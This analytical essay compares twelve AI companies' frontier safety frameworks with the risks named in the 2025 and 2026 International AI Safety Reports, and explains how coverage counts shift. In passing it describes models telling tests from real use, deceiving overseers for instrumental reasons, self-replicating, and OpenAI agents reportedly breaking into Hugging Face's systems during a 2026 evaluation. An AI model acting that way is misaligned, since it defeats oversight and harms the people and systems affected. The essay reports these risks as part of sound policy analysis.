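# Frontier safety frameworks compared with the International AI Safety Report's list of risks

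## The Report, the company frameworks, and what comparing them can show

The International AI Safety Report is a periodic survey of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots, image generators and coding agents that can do many different tasks. It groups the risks into three categories, malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and covers specific risks in separate sections. A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes about its own most capable models. In it, the company names the severe dangers it will test for and states what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. Experts from some thirty countries contributed to the Report, so its list of risks is a convenient basis for comparing what each company has promised about each risk. How much this comparison can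 show depends on the purposes of the two kinds of document.

### The International AI Safety Report

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there asked for a common evidence base on advanced AI, and the UK then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, to chair the work. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, an interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second followed in February 2026. Bengio also co-chairs a newer, separate body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released a preliminary report in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

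The UK's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the government's procedures for the first report, which give the Chair the final decision on scope, writers and wording. Governments nominate a panel of experts to advise the Chair, who decides when the panel cannot agree. A member who still dissents from the near-final text may have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix. Reports must stay neutral on policy and make no policy recommendations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second edition, describe much the same arrangement, in which the writing team had full discretion over the content and the panel offered only technical feedback.

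More than 30 people wrote the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and the consolidated draft then went to the panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated panel members. The countries include China, India and the UK but not the United States, although nine of the twelve companies with frameworks are American. The governments did not approve the text, which carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent their views.

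The industry reviewers who saw the Report before publication included eight of the twelve companies whose frameworks it describes: Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. These companies could correct mistakes about their own policies, but they also had an interest in how the Report described them. Reviewers had no vote, and the writers decided which comments to use. The Report is therefore a fairly independent source on the frameworks.

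### The three categories, and two meanings of "systemic risk"

The International AI Safety Report sorts risks by how the harm comes about. Malicious use means deliberately using AI to cause harm, such as when a scammer clones a daughter's voice and phones her parents for money. Malfunctions cause harm when AI fails or acts in ways nobody intended, for example when a chatbot gives misleading medical advice and the user follows it. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of capable AI across society and the economy. For example, publishers might hand routine writing to AI and stop hiring junior writers, even if every system works as its maker intended and nobody misuses one.

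The Report acknowledges that its categories overlap. If a coding assistant writes insecure software and a criminal exploits the flaw, a malfunction and a malicious use have both contributed to the breach. The Report also warns that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe, or that it calls for policy action. It therefore does not present its list as risks for which companies should have thresholds, and anyone who uses the list that way is adding an assumption.

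The Report and the EU's AI Act, the Union's main AI law, use "systemic risk" differently. The Report uses the phrase for risks that result from widespread deployment, and notes in a footnote that the Act applies it to models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reproduces the Act's full definition, which is based on the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It covers effects on the EU market, and on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, that can spread at scale. The Act's own examples include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would pose a systemic risk in the EU sense, but the Report classes that danger as malicious use.

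This can mislead anyone who searches the frameworks by keyword. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, asks companies to define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of what a model can do. The passage appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the twelve frameworks by METR, a research non-profit that works on frontier model safety. A company that follows the Code may well write "systemic risk" in its framework and mean weapons or cyberattacks. A reader who searches for the term to find material on jobs will then get unrelated results.

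### How a framework works

Most frameworks rely mainly on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2, since replaced, contains a clear example.

Companies decide which abilities to test for by using threat models, METR's term for plausible routes to catastrophic harm. For example, someone with modest scientific training who could not make a biological or chemical weapon alone might manage it with a capable model as a tutor.

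Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with uplift trials, which measure how much a novice gains from using the model. It also examined how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored its accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark.

Anthropic compares the results with a threshold it calls CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, covers substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state that already has expert teams.

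The response is the "then" part of the commitment. A model that crosses the CBRN-3 threshold must meet Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards for security and deployment. The security standard requires the company to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's restrictions. The deployment standard requires access controls and real-time monitoring, so that customers cannot easily use the dangerous ability.

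Developers can apply stronger safeguards without proof that a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that their new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. These developers applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

Other companies build the same parts differently. In the versions METR examined, OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" may not be released to users until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and one that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Meta starts from outcomes and asks how far its model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a given threat scenario. xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores.

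Some frameworks lack certain parts. METR finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. It lists Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA as the three without capability thresholds. But NVIDIA grades its models by a risk score, Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harm in context, and both attach measures to the result. A comparison that accepted only capability thresholds would rate these two companies lower for using a different method.

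### The Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023, so it is not a disinterested observer of them. The first company policy appeared that September. The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

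Each signatory undertook to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable", to explain how they chose those thresholds, and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. They also agreed to say how they will keep risks below the thresholds and, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate".

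The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* summarises the examples of severe risks that ministers gave at the same summit. One was a model that helps malicious actors acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. Another was AI that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating itself. Both risks depend on what a particular model can do, which a developer can at least try to test before release. It is much harder to think of a test on a single model that would reveal its effect on employment.

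In the AGORA copy, the signatories also pledge to prioritise research on the societal risks of frontier AI and to develop ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content came from AI. These pledges appear in a separate list of best practices, with no thresholds attached. Companies therefore dealt with some risks outside their frameworks from the outset.

Four more companies had joined the voluntary commitments by December 2025. But METR's list of published frameworks from that month, about ten months after the deadline, does not include six of the original sixteen: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

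### What a comparison can and cannot show

The Report is written mainly for governments, which face what it calls an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The Report therefore covers risks whether the evidence for them is strong or weak, including some that no single developer could do much about, and it does not recommend what anyone should do. A framework, by contrast, is a company's set of rules for its own models. It sets out when staff must test, who oversees the process, and what must be in place before a release. The company can change these rules, and by METR's count all twelve frameworks provide for updates, though the EU and California have begun to write parts of the practice into law.

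For each risk the Report names, a reader can check whether a company's framework includes a trigger (a threshold or some other criterion) and a response tied to it. The version of Anthropic's policy described above has both for help with chemical weapons. Other risks are mentioned without either, or not mentioned. Readers can settle disagreements about these points by checking the published texts.

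The comparison does not show whether a company keeps its commitments. Checking that would require access to test results and to the decisions that followed. The Seoul text allows companies to withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

The comparison also cannot establish that a risk is well managed. A company's promised response depends on tests detecting the dangerous ability that triggers it. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so a dangerous ability could go undetected and the response never start, even if the company acts in good faith. METR finds a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing in only seven of the twelve frameworks. Similarly, a risk's absence from a framework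 does not show that the company neglects it. Developers can remove sexual images from training data, filter a model's outputs and close fraudsters' accounts without a capability threshold, so a framework that omits deepfakes or scams leaves open how much the company does about them.

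## Choosing the edition of the Report to measure against

The gaps a reader finds in a framework depend on which edition of the Report they use, because the two editions list different risks. The January 2025 edition, which the UK government published, gives thirteen risks a section each. The February 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, has eight such sections.

### The two lists

The table pairs each named risk with its nearest counterpart in the other edition.

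| Category | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
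| Malfunctions | Bias | No section |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Systemic risks | Global AI research and development divide | No section |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | No section |
| Systemic risks | Risks to the environment | No section |
| Systemic risks | Risks to privacy | No section |
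| Systemic risks | Risks of copyright infringement | No section |
| Systemic risks | No section | Risks to human autonomy |
| **Total** | **13** | **8** |

Seven risks appear in both editions, mostly under slightly different names. The later edition drops the sections on six others and adds one on human autonomy, which covers how AI affects people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. The malicious use category keeps all four of its risks, while the systemic category falls from six to two.

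The 2025 chapter on risks also has a section on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Open release is a way of distributing a model that can make many different harms more or less likely, so this section does not add a fourteenth risk to the list. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which preceded the first full edition, used the term "cross-cutting risk factor" for such conditions and kept them separate from the risks. The 2026 edition discusses open-weight models in its chapter on risk management.

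### Why the list shrank

In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio explains that the team consulted widely and then narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. His reasons are that rigorous analysis is especially valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower Report would complement other assessments, including the work of the UN's scientific panel.

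Governments had already drawn a similar line in the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 summit. They singled out risks at the frontier, such as misuse, loss of control and threats to cybersecurity, and separately recognised broader effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Bengio and colleagues now concentrate on frontier risks. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the 2025 edition also addressed. The research divide and market concentration also no longer have their own sections, but they are not listed in the footnote.

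The "emerging" risks on the 2026 list include some that already cause harm, such as criminals' use of AI for scams and blackmail. The list leaves out some well-evidenced risks and keeps others with weaker evidence. Among the harms that the 2025 edition classed as well established, the 2026 list keeps scams, fake sexual images and unreliable outputs but drops bias and privacy violations. It also keeps four risks for which the 2025 edition described the evidence as only gradually emerging: large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

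The frontier test is also debatable for some risks. Training and running AI takes large amounts of computing power, and the 2025 edition reported that the resulting use of energy, water and raw materials showed no clear sign of slowing. One could reasonably call that a frontier risk. The removal of environmental risk makes more sense as a division of labour between two scientific bodies than as a judgement about how serious the risk is. Neither of Bengio's reasons is that the omitted risks had become smaller, and the 2025 edition had reported growing evidence of bias.

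### What the UN panel covers

The UN General Assembly established the panel in 2025. When the 2026 edition of the Report came out that February, the panel had not yet published an assessment, so the dropped topics had no new home for several months. Its first output appeared on 1 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) announced that forty experts had produced it and that a first comprehensive report would follow in 2027. The findings fall into seven domains:

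- the science of AI and its likely course;
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture;
- economic implications;
- security, systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers in some depth five of the six topics that no longer have their own sections. On market concentration, the panel points to steps in the supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market, such as ASML in the most advanced chip-printing machines and TSMC in leading-edge chip production. On the global divide, it reports that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China 15%. It argues that access to AI tools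 is only part of the problem, because countries that depend on foreign models may have little say over the standards and safeguards built into them.

The economic chapter covers jobs, as the Report does, but goes further into growth and the distribution of gains. The forecasts it collects range from conservative estimates that AI will add under 1% to productivity over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises roughly tenfold and real wages fall sharply. The panel treats who receives the gains as the main unresolved issue.

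The panel describes significantly growing environmental impacts, including energy and water use, greenhouse gas emissions, demand for critical minerals, and electronic waste. The harm falls disproportionately on the global South. The panel also lists the environment among its evidence gaps, because nobody yet measures and reports these effects in a standard way across an AI system's whole life, from raw materials to disposal. It plans a separate brief on the subject.

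The panel treats bias and privacy mainly as questions of human rights. It discusses discrimination by biased systems, which often affects marginalised groups, and the large-scale collection of personal data that AI encourages. It mentions copyright only in passing, naming legal clarity about copyrighted training data as one of the conditions for attracting investment and including copyright law among the frameworks whose adaptation may need deeper study.

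The division of labour is therefore incomplete. Neither body covers copyright for now, while both discuss cyberattacks, manipulation, biological misuse and loss of control. The panel's mandate also excludes military uses of AI, which the panel takes to include chemical and biological misuse in the military domain.

The panel's report would be awkward to use as a third list because its chapters combine opportunities with risks and do not set out one risk per section as the Report does. The panel also says that it focused on some of the most pressing risks and did not try to consider every possible one. For a comparison, the panel's report is useful for its newer evidence on the topics that the 2026 edition left out.

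### The same framework under both lists

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, shows how much the choice of edition matters. According to the summary by Bengio and colleagues, version 3.0 of its framework deals with five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyber misuse;
- harmful manipulation;
- machine-learning research and development, where the concern is a model that can do AI research itself;
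- misalignment, where a system pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

Four of the five areas have a counterpart among the named risks. The weapons area corresponds to biological and chemical risks, cyber misuse to cyberattacks, harmful manipulation to influence and manipulation, and misalignment to loss of control. AI research by models has no section of its own in either edition. This matching is a reader's judgement, since the Report does not assign the frameworks' areas to its own sections. It is also a loose test, because it covers only whether a framework addresses a risk, not how strong the response is.

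Google DeepMind's framework touches 4 of the 8 risks named in the Report's 2026 edition (50%) and 4 of the 13 named in the 2025 edition (about 31%). A critic could therefore cite the Report to argue that the framework deals with less than a third of the risks international experts have identified, while a defender could cite it to argue that the framework deals with half.

Changing the list can also change how companies compare with one another. The areas listed for the chip maker NVIDIA are cyber offence, the same four types of weapon, persuasion and manipulation, and unlawful discrimination at scale. The first three match risks on the 2026 list, which gives NVIDIA 3 of 8, or 38%, and puts it behind Google DeepMind. Discrimination, the one area that sets NVIDIA apart, matches only the 2025 section on bias, so on the older list NVIDIA has 4 of 13, the same as Google DeepMind.

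The 2025 list also generally lowers frameworks' scores, because it has more systemic risks and most frameworks focus on what a single model can do. A framework that covered every malicious use and every malfunction but no systemic risk would score 6 of 8 (75%) on the 2026 list and 7 of 13 (54%) on the 2025 list.

### Why the fractions mislead

A fraction of this kind counts each section heading as one unit of risk, but the headings depend partly on editing. The 2025 edition covered market concentration and single points of failure in one section. If it had used two, Google DeepMind's score would have dropped from 4 of 13 to 4 of 14, even though neither the company's policy nor the risks had changed.

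The named risks also differ in how much harm they could do. The interim version defined risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and a count of headings measures neither. Reliability and biological risks each add one to the total, though the first could mean a chatbot giving someone a wrong date and the second a weapon causing a pandemic.

The strength of the evidence also varies. The interim version included some malicious uses for completeness, despite evidence that they "may currently not be serious risks at all". The International AI Safety Report 2026 still calls the evidence base uneven. It finds robust empirical evidence of harm from AI-generated media, for example, while the case for some future risks rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

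Weighting the fraction by the importance of each risk is difficult because the Report supplies no weights, and reasonable people would choose different ones. Someone who worries most about catastrophe might count biological and chemical risks and loss of control three times each, and every other risk on the 2026 list once. Google DeepMind's framework would then touch 8 out of 12, or 67%. Someone who cares most about harm that is already happening might instead count criminal content, cyberattacks and reliability three times each, and the rest once. The same framework would then touch 6 out of 14, or 43%.

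These weights are invented for illustration, but no agreed set exists to replace them. Bengio and colleagues say that prioritising such diverse risks is a challenge for policymakers, and that evidence is lacking on how to measure the risks' severity, prevalence and timing. Listing the risks a framework leaves out is therefore more informative than counting them.

### A rule for choosing the list

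The 2026 list is the better choice for questions about a company's position today. It draws on evidence published before December 2025, whereas the 2025 edition was completed on 5 December 2024. The 2026 list is also the only one of the two with a section on human autonomy, so anyone asking what companies promise about dependence on AI companions needs it.

The 2025 list is the right one for questions about the environment, bias, privacy, copyright, the research divide or market concentration, because the 2026 list does not cover these subjects. For example, a framework that omits energy use would not be marked down against the 2026 list.

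In these cases, the category should come from the older edition, but the evidence need not. To check whether a developer has made any commitment about its data centres' water use, for example, a reader can take the category from the 2025 edition and current evidence from the United Nations panel. The panel has little on copyright, so the reader will need more recent legal sources for that topic.

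Adding human autonomy to the thirteen older risks makes a checklist of fourteen. The checklist is useful for someone who wants to overlook as little as possible, but a percentage calculated from it would have the same faults as the other percentages.

Comparisons over time need to use the same edition of the Report. If an analyst scored Google DeepMind's framework at 31% against the 2025 edition and a colleague later scored it at 50% against the 2026 edition, the company would appear to have made considerable progress. To find out whether it had, they would need to score the old and new versions of the framework against the same edition.

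## What the Report itself says about the company frameworks

The Report's fullest account of the company frameworks, in the February 2026 edition, includes a table of twelve frameworks and the risks each one addresses. The table does not sort those risks by the Report's own three categories. Sorting them shows that nearly all the frameworks cover weapons and cyberattacks, few cover much else, and none lists a systemic risk.

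### From a handful of policies to twelve

The January 2025 edition was finished about two months before the deadline companies had accepted at Seoul, too early to describe most of the frameworks. More than half of the twelve appeared after that, so at most five companies had one when 2025 began.

The team then issued two Key Updates to keep decision-makers informed before the next edition. The first, in October 2025, covered capabilities and risks, and the second, in November, covered risk management. In *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced a framework, more than double the number at the start of the year.

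The 2026 edition words this slightly differently, saying that twelve companies "published or updated" frameworks in 2025, since some of the twelve already had frameworks before then. The summary in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) omits this distinction and says that all twelve published their frameworks in 2025.

No Key Update appears to have followed the February 2026 edition. The Australian page, which the department revised in June 2026, still lists two Key Updates. The UN panel that Bengio co-chairs published a brief on loss of control in September 2026, but that brief belongs to a separate series.

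### What the writers found in the frameworks

The Second Key Update by Bengio and colleagues lists four elements that frameworks commonly include: model evaluations, capability thresholds, security measures, and mitigations that range from restricting access to pausing deployment or development.

The International AI Safety Report found that the company frameworks focus mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber capabilities, and autonomous behaviour by models. The 2026 edition repeats this finding and adds that a minority of companies also cover other risks, such as unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. Several companies also added sections during 2025 on harmful manipulation, misalignment, and autonomous replication and adaptation, which is a model's ability to copy itself to other machines and keep itself running there.

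Companies that address the same danger may still handle it differently. Bengio and colleagues report that frameworks vary in how often the company tests its models and in the buffer it leaves between a test result and the threshold. A wide buffer makes it less likely that a model will improve enough to cross the threshold unnoticed between tests. Responses also vary, as some companies would only pause development while others provide for deleting the model's weights.

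The best evidence that such policies affect real releases is the precautionary safeguards that developers adopted in 2025. Bengio and colleagues identify these developers as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and say all three were concerned that their models could help people make biological weapons. This evidence is limited because it relies on the companies' accounts of their own tests and precautions.

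### The weaknesses they identify

A framework states when a company will act, but usually not how much risk the company is willing to accept. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk, linking a model's abilities to that level, or choosing the right response. Risk thresholds are therefore often implicit. For example, if a company promises to delay a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, a reader can infer that the company considers the risk too high, but not how likely or how deadly an attack would have to be for it to reach that conclusion.

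The Report's 2026 edition notes that the frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation and nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. Some contain numbers, such as the benchmark thresholds in the frameworks of xAI and Magic, another AI developer, but these measure what a model can do. A high score on a biology test does not measure how much more likely an attack becomes once the model is on sale.

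Few outsiders have checked whether companies follow their frameworks because, according to Bengio and colleagues, most of the frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standard external audit exists. There is also no established way to validate a developer's decision, before release, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Readers therefore have to take the company's word both when it sets the threshold and when it decides that a model is safe enough.

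The Second Key Update cites a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on marking the origin of AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights, which is one of the main protections that frameworks promise when a model crosses a threshold. The study suggests where companies might fall short on their frameworks, but it looked at older promises and doesn't show that they have.

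Better documentation would make checking easier. Several leading developers' frameworks now refer to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear engineering. But the International AI Safety Report describes the AI industry's use of safety cases as inconsistent. It cites an OECD analysis of twenty organisations, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically tested whether their documented controls worked. Other studies found that even leading firms with frameworks often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

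The frameworks also do not fully match international risk management standards. These standards typically have four connected parts: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the process. To evaluate a risk, an organisation compares its level with criteria it has already set. This is hard for a company that has never stated what level of risk it accepts, so the implicit thresholds probably explain some of the mismatch.

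Finally, the frameworks concentrate on a subset of risks. Bengio and colleagues give unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery as examples of prominent risks that receive less emphasis, and neither appears in any of the twelve entries in their table. Elsewhere in the chapter, they use intimate imagery to illustrate a market failure in which victims bear psychological and social costs that are not included in the cost of developing the product. This gives companies less reason to spend money on prevention, although it does not show why any particular company left the subject out of its framework.

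The Report calls the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations in the field currently use. It leaves open how well they work, since that depends on how fully companies carry them out. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview at the 2026 launch, Bengio argued that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and that it was therefore up to policymakers to act. This was his own view, and the Report makes no such recommendation.

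### The twelve frameworks, sorted by the Report's categories

The table below condenses the 2026 edition's list of covered risks and sorts the entries into the Report's categories. The last column holds entries that don't closely match any risk the edition names. There is no column for systemic risks because none of the entries fall in that category.

| Developer and framework | Malicious use | Malfunctions | No matching section in the 2026 edition |
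|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical; cyber | None | AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | CBRN weapons; cyber operations (under assessment) | None | Autonomous AI research |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation | Misalignment | Machine-learning research |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | Biological; cyber | None | None |
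| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN weapons; cyber | None | Automated AI research |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons; cyber | Advanced autonomy | AI research, as part of autonomy |
| NVIDIA, Frontier AI Risk Assessment | CBRN; cyber; persuasion and manipulation | None | Unlawful discrimination at scale |
| Cohere, Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malware; child sexual exploitation | Insecure code | Illegal discriminatory outcomes |
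| xAI, Risk Management Framework | CBRN and cyber weapons | Loss of control | None |
| Magic, AGI Readiness Policy | Biological weapons; cyber | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Automated AI research |
| Naver, AI Safety Framework | Biochemical weapons | Loss of control | None |
| G42, Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological; cyber; advanced manipulation | Autonomous operation | None |

Counting the entries under each of the eight named risks gives the following result.

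| Named risk, 2026 edition | Frameworks listing it | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | 1 | Cohere, in part |
| Influence and manipulation | 3 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, G42 |
| Cyberattacks | 11 | All except Naver |
| Biological and chemical risks | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Reliability challenges | 1 | Cohere, in part |
| Loss of control | 2 to 9 | Depends on the definition |
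| Labour market impacts | 0 | None |
| Risks to human autonomy | 0 | None |

Some of these counts depend on how broadly one reads a short entry. The eleven for cyberattacks include Anthropic, whose entry describes cyber operations as "under assessment", and Cohere, whose entry mentions only malware. Naver could also be counted, for a total of twelve, because its entry covers misuse in general and gives biochemical weapons as an example. Excluding Anthropic and Cohere from the original eleven leaves nine. Cohere's entry on malicious use might similarly extend to weapons.

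Both rows with only one company are Cohere's, and both are partial matches. Child sexual exploitation is one part of the Report's section on criminal content, which also covers scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images of adults. Insecure code is one kind of unreliable output, along with invented facts and misleading advice.

The two zeros, for employment and human autonomy, are firmer because no entry mentions either. The entries for Anthropic, Microsoft, Magic and G42 do contain some form of the word "autonomy", but there it refers to a model acting without supervision, not to people making their own choices.

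Some risks in the company frameworks also lack a full match in the Report's sections. Six companies list automated AI research, the most common subject in the table after weapons and cyberattacks, but the Report has no section on it. Six companies also list the full set of CBRN weapons, while the Report's section is about biological and chemical ones. Cohere and NVIDIA list discrimination, which has a match only on the 2025 list.

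### Four ways to count loss of control

Companies use different words for related dangers, so the count for loss of control rises from two to nine as the definition broadens.

| What counts as loss of control | Frameworks added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase "loss of control" | xAI, Naver | 2 |
| Also misalignment | Google DeepMind | 3 |
| Also autonomy or self-replication | Microsoft, Magic, G42 | 6 |
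| Also automated AI research | OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon | 9 |

The first definition is easy to apply but depends on wording. It would oddly include Naver for using the right phrase but exclude Google DeepMind's entry, which pairs misalignment with "instrumental reasoning", in which a model takes steps, such as deceiving an overseer, because they serve its aim.

The third definition adds abilities that would let a system escape control. The Report describes loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A model that can copy itself to other machines and keep running there comes close to that description. Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" and G42's "autonomous operation" are less specific, since they could also cover a model that works alone for days on a harmless task and that a person could still switch off.

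The UN Scientific Panel on AI's brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition is broader than the Report's, which requires that there be no clear way to regain control. The panel wrote the brief after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in the summer of 2026.

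In the UN Scientific Panel on AI's announcement of the brief, Bengio said that people could lose control of an AI system that has the wrong goal, can act on it, and works in surroundings that do not prevent it. Google DeepMind's misalignment entry addresses the wrong goal, and the entries on autonomy and self-replication address part of the ability to act on it. On this reading, the third definition, which gives a total of six companies, is the most reasonable of the four. It includes companies that address only one of these conditions, so the total does not show that six companies have a plan for the whole scenario.

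The fourth definition is broader still. A company may list the ability to automate AI research because it could speed up progress until developers no longer understood or controlled what they were building. The company may equally worry that a rival or a thief would gain the same advantage. Such research can also take place entirely under human direction. The table does not give the companies' reasons, so anyone who counts all nine is assuming a motive that the entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon do not state.

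The choice of definition also affects whether the table supports the Report's summary, which says that most frameworks focus on CBRN threats, cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. The table supports the first two. The entries for autonomous behaviour reach a majority only if automated AI research is counted. Under the third definition, which also includes the loss of control and misalignment entries, the total is exactly half. The summary may still be right, because it is based on analyses of the frameworks, which contain much more than the table does.

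### Do the frameworks cover similar risks?

The caption to the Report's table describes the frameworks as covering "similar risks (with slight variations)". This is fair for weapons and cyberattacks. Ten of the twelve frameworks list both, and Naver's and Cohere's list one each. These two risks account for 22 of the matches between the frameworks and the eight named risks, out of a total of 29 under the narrowest definition of loss of control (76%) or 36 under the broadest (61%).

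Many of the frameworks match exactly the same set of named risks. Under the narrowest definition, the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Magic match the same two risks and no others. Under the broadest, six frameworks match the same three, with xAI replacing Meta in the group. No framework lists a systemic risk or matches more than four of the eight named risks.

The description fits less well outside this core. Cohere's framework lists cyberattacks, as most of the others do, but hardly any of them list its other concerns. Only three companies list manipulation, and the number that list loss of control can more than quadruple depending on the definition. These differences are substantial for readers concerned about election interference or runaway systems.

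The table's caption makes the frameworks look more uniform than the surrounding text does. Bengio and colleagues write that the frameworks vary in the risks they cover and differ substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability. Both descriptions can be true, because the frameworks share a core and differ beyond it.

The companies differ more in the table's other column, on risk levels and responses, so two that list the same risk can make very different commitments about it. Several use the label "high" but respond to it differently. Meta does not release a model that reaches "High", and Naver does not deploy a high-risk system. Microsoft requires further review and mitigation at "High", while OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards. At MR5, its top score, NVIDIA requires a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee.

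### How far to trust the count

Each entry in the table reduces a policy to a few words, so some distinctions are lost. For example, Anthropic's row describes the safety levels from ASL-4 upwards as not yet defined, but the same version of the policy does define the higher CBRN-4 threshold. A reader who relied on the row alone might conclude that Anthropic had set no threshold above ASL-3.

The heading "covered risks" is also looser than this comparison's definition of "covered", which requires a threshold or criterion and a response tied to it. Anthropic's entry on cyber operations probably does not meet that definition, because a risk still under assessment may have no threshold. If it has none, it counts here as named only. For other companies, the table gives risk levels for the framework as a whole, and a reader cannot always tell whether they apply to every risk in the row. The counts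 above are therefore counts of the subjects a framework raises, and they probably overstate how many it covers in the stricter sense.

The table covers only frameworks, so a risk's absence from it is weak evidence about what a company does elsewhere. Cohere's framework includes risks from ordinary use, and it may look broader than the others partly because the other companies address those risks in other documents.

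The table also lists the frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025. Companies have since replaced some of those versions, so any claim about a company's present policy needs to be based on its current document.

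## Choosing which company documents count as coverage

The comparison also depends on which company documents a reader accepts as evidence. In the month the 2026 edition came out, Anthropic replaced the policy that the Report's table describes, and OpenAI has since added a second framework. The table also leaves out usage policies, model specifications and other documents in which companies make promises about some risks.

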